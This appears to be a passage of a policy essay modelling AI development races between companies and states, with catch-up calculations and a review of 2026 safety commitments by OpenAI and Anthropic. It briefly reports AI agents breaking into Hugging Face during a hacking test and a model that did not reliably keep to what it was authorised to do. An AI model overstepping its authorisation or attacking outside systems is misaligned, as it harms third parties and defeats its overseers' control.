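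One exception is that extra teams make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 10 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. If all capabilities are public, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 per cent. Another exception is that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters less. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, the risk is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and 56 per cent if they are private.

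A breakthrough that everyone knows about should calm a race between companies, at least for a while, because the leader can take more precautions with less risk of losing its lead and, in the patent model, the follower might give up. This is nearly the opposite of what happens between states, where a visible breakthrough can give a rival a reason to attack. But AI companies usually catch up within months, and then the race is close again.

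The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every team suffers equally from a disaster. It leaves out the lawsuits, regulators and angry customers a company might face if its own product failed. Enmity between companies is also probably well below 1, since losing a race usually costs a company only money. But even an enmity of 0.1 leaves a 12 per cent risk when there are five teams, everyone's capability is public and *μ* is 2. People who run AI companies may also think a competitor's success would be much worse than a loss of profits, especially if they don't trust the competitor with powerful AI.

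### How numbers shorten a lead

Having more competitors also shortens the time before one of them matches the leader's advance. Suppose each competitor has a 15 per cent chance of matching it in any month, independently of the others. A single competitor would take 6.7 months on average (1/0.15). With four competitors, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48 per cent, so the first would take about 2.1 months on average.

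| Number of competitors | Average time until the first catches up | Leader still alone after 3 months | Leader still alone after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 months | 61% | 38% |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 38% | 14% |
| 4 | 2.1 months | 14% | 2% |
| 8 | 1.4 months | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The last of the four takes about 13 months on average, so a leader can lose its monopoly quickly and still be well ahead of most of its rivals.

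With more competitors, the leader is more likely to lose its lead while it tests carefully. If it spends an extra month on tests before releasing its model, there is a 15 per cent chance that a single competitor will match it in that time, but a 48 per cent chance that at least one of four will. But a company also gains less by rushing to get a monopoly that will probably last only two months.

Real competitors don't succeed independently, because they read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and buy similar chips. Suppose that each month there is a 10 per cent chance of a leak or publication that lets all four catch up at once. If each competitor's overall chance of catching up in a month is still 15 per cent, its chance in a month without a leak is about 5.6 per cent. The leader then stays alone for 3.5 months on average instead of 2.1, but about a third of the time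 all four catch up together. If catching up depended entirely on such leaks, the leader would stay alone for as long with four competitors as with one.

Shared limits have a similar effect. If the advance needs a new kind of chip that nobody else can buy for six months, all four competitors wait, and the first catches up after about eight months. A law that made every company wait before using a new method would delay all four too, but it would also delay the leader. When competitors are already working on the same advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been in April 2026, a calculation that assumes they start at the announcement overstates the lead.

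### What companies have said they will do

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, keeping this promise would remove a team from the race when the race is most dangerous.

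OpenAI's promise to help a value-aligned competitor that is close to building AGI suits a race with one clear leader. If three competitors each had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would have to choose which to help, and could argue that it was just as close itself. It would also decide whether a competitor counted as value-aligned, and no outsider could make it keep the promise.

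*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of OpenAI's aims that its chief executive published in April 2026, leaves out the promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact, so the company's two published statements did not agree. In the new principles, OpenAI does expect periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. That is much vaguer than the promise, but it may be more useful among near-equals, because nobody has to decide which company is ahead.

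OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous models, also takes competitors' actions into account. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

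These conditions are sensible, but the check on overall risk gets easier to pass as more companies relax their rules. Suppose a competitor's unsafe model creates a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and a second such model would raise it to 11 per cent. OpenAI could call that increase small, but if the next three companies did the same, the risk would reach 14 per cent. Requiring better safeguards than the competitor's limits the risk somewhat, but not by much if the competitor has hardly any.

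The clause may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

Anthropic has also changed its rules. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

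The argument for this is that a pause by one of several equal companies might only give a less careful company the lead. But near-equals rarely have a significant lead. If "significant" meant six months, then on the earlier figures a company with four competitors would have such a lead after only 2 per cent of its advances. The policy therefore excuses Anthropic from pausing in almost exactly the conditions where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger. But it does not forbid a pause, and in November Anthropic chose to delay a model.

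### Whether companies raced in 2026

The record from 2026 is more mixed than these models predict. If they were right, several nearly equal companies with a good idea of each other's progress should have cut back on safety that year.

In April, Anthropic gave up sales by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. This gave the partners only a 16-day head start before OpenAI released a comparable model.

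By August the leading companies seemed to be slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If that applied to everything the company did, work that used to take five months would take six on the same chips.

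On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026), but began releasing the model itself two days later. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, under 5 November.

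Later in September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is a clear case of a company giving up a release during a close race. But thezvi noted that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving, so the gap in its releases lasted two months at most.

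Companies also began to promise restraint together. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, joint regulation of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and safety coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed within hours and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Cheng (2026) cautioned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

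At the White House on 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Two months later, *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation and announced that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, from November to January, before starting to train its next flagship model. He said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

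| Step | Restraint shown or promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview (April) | Shown |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | Shown, for two weeks |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber capabilities (September) | Shown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Shown, but version 6.2 came out by late November |
| Both companies accept outside evaluators (September) | Promised |
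| Companies sign the White House accord (September) | Promised, with no penalty for breaking it |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Partly shown, since the delay runs until January |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits on superintelligence (November) | Proposed |

Most of the restraint companies have shown followed a discovery about their own AI systems. This matters because a company whose AI breaks into another firm faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, while its competitors may benefit. It therefore has a selfish reason for caution that doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves this reason out. The reason is weaker for harms that are hard to trace or so large that they would hurt everyone.

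The delays of two weeks, six weeks and two months were also shorter than the four to seven months by which the best open-weight models trail the frontier. But the leading companies were much closer to each other, so a company that delayed could still lose its place. In the earlier example with four competitors, the chance that at least one matches an advance within six weeks is 62 per cent.

Public evidence probably makes the companies look more careful than they are, because they announce their delays and have no reason to announce tests they skipped. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, or how much testing a model would have received without a close competitor.

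Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees have some influence because the companies compete closely for staff. That competition can spread safety practices as well as secrets. Amodei says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

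thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but doubts the larger strategy behind it. Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that others will copy its standards, which he argues also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He points out that a company can set an example from second place. His objection is a strong one if Anthropic's own standards are too low, as he believes. If they are high enough to prevent a disaster, spreading them might be worth some extra racing.

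### Making everyone slow down

The November 2026 proposals are meant to solve the problem that no company wants to slow down alone. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels without matching safety improvements, though he doesn't specify the levels.

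Using the earlier figures, if only one company waited, the chance that at least one of four competitors would match its advance is 73 per cent within 60 days and 86 per cent within 90 days. If the law made everyone wait, a competitor two months behind would finish its waiting period two months after the leader, and the order would stay the same. But a company outside the law's reach would gain the full 60 or 90 days. So would one that used its new model secretly, which is why Amodei also wants evaluators inside every frontier developer.

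Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. As Ya Libnan describes the plan, companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. It suggested that all companies do the same so everyone can see how fast AI is advancing.

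In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing this information could make the race more dangerous, because companies would know exactly how close they were. But the companies already know from each other's products roughly where they stand, and they cannot enforce a common pace without measuring it. Armstrong and colleagues also concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. Publishing the figures would therefore help most alongside an enforceable limit, and might do harm if no limit followed.

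David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. The criticism has some merit, because checking each model costs a company with one family of models far less than it costs businesses that customise many small ones. But Diario TI reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies. Anthropic also gives something up now by delaying its own model, although it had just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares and could afford to wait. Exempting smaller developers creates a different problem, because people can download and alter those developers' models, some of which may eventually be as dangerous as today's frontier models.

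### Several companies but one national lead

A race that looks close from inside a country can look different from abroad. Suppose two American companies are two weeks apart, and the best Chinese company is six months behind them. Each American company sees a competitor that might overtake it any day, while the Chinese government sees an American lead of six months.

The difference is larger for future breakthroughs. If four American companies and one Chinese company each have the same chance of making the next one, there is an 80 per cent chance that it will be American, so China can expect to fall behind. In Bas and Coe's model, that expectation gives a state a motive to attack before anyone has the technology. Each American company sees the others as a threat to its business, but Beijing may see the four together as a national programme with four chances of success.

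Advances also tend to spread faster within a country than between countries, because researchers can change jobs freely and companies use the same suppliers. This makes sabotage less useful, since if a rival state wrecked the leading company's data centres, another American company would be in the lead within weeks. A state that relied on the threat of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would have to be ready to hit several companies at once. It might think that too dangerous, but any attack it did make would be larger.

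For the same reason, a pause by one company does little to reassure a foreign government. When Anthropic delays a model for six weeks and OpenAI carries on, the American lead hardly changes. A law that bound all American companies would shorten that lead, so a government that wants to stay ahead may refuse to pass one. Each 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too. They might slow down somewhat, since some of their progress seems to depend on learning from American models.

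Amodei would combine the slowdown with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres, because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. This could give American companies more time for safety work while the United States keeps its lead. But the Chinese government may conclude that the United States is slowing down only as far as its lead allows and does not intend to let China catch up. China would then have little reason to slow down in return.

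A large enough breakthrough might lead a government to take over the company that made it, or to merge several companies into a national project. That would end the race at home, and fewer teams usually means less risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the reduction in risk could be small if the change turned a commercial race into a race between states. With everyone's capability public and *μ* at 2, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45 per cent risk of disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 face a 42 per cent risk. The model leaves out the benefit of combining the companies' talent, which might put a merged project far enough ahead to take more care. But a larger lead would also frighten other states more if a government held it than if it belonged to a company that sells its models to anyone.

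So far the American government has moved more cautiously. In August, Siegler described a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, and the September accord left the companies to police themselves. But governments can influence a company without owning it, by classifying its research, restricting who works there or becoming its most important customer.

A breakthrough with military uses would most likely prompt secrecy. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but Ya Libnan reports that it alarmed cryptographers enough to lead to an emergency review group. Because Anthropic announced the discovery, people in every country can start looking for replacements for the standards. An intelligence agency that learnt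 of a more practical attack first might want to keep it secret and use it. Each time an American company went quiet, foreign governments would then have to wonder whether it had found something similar.
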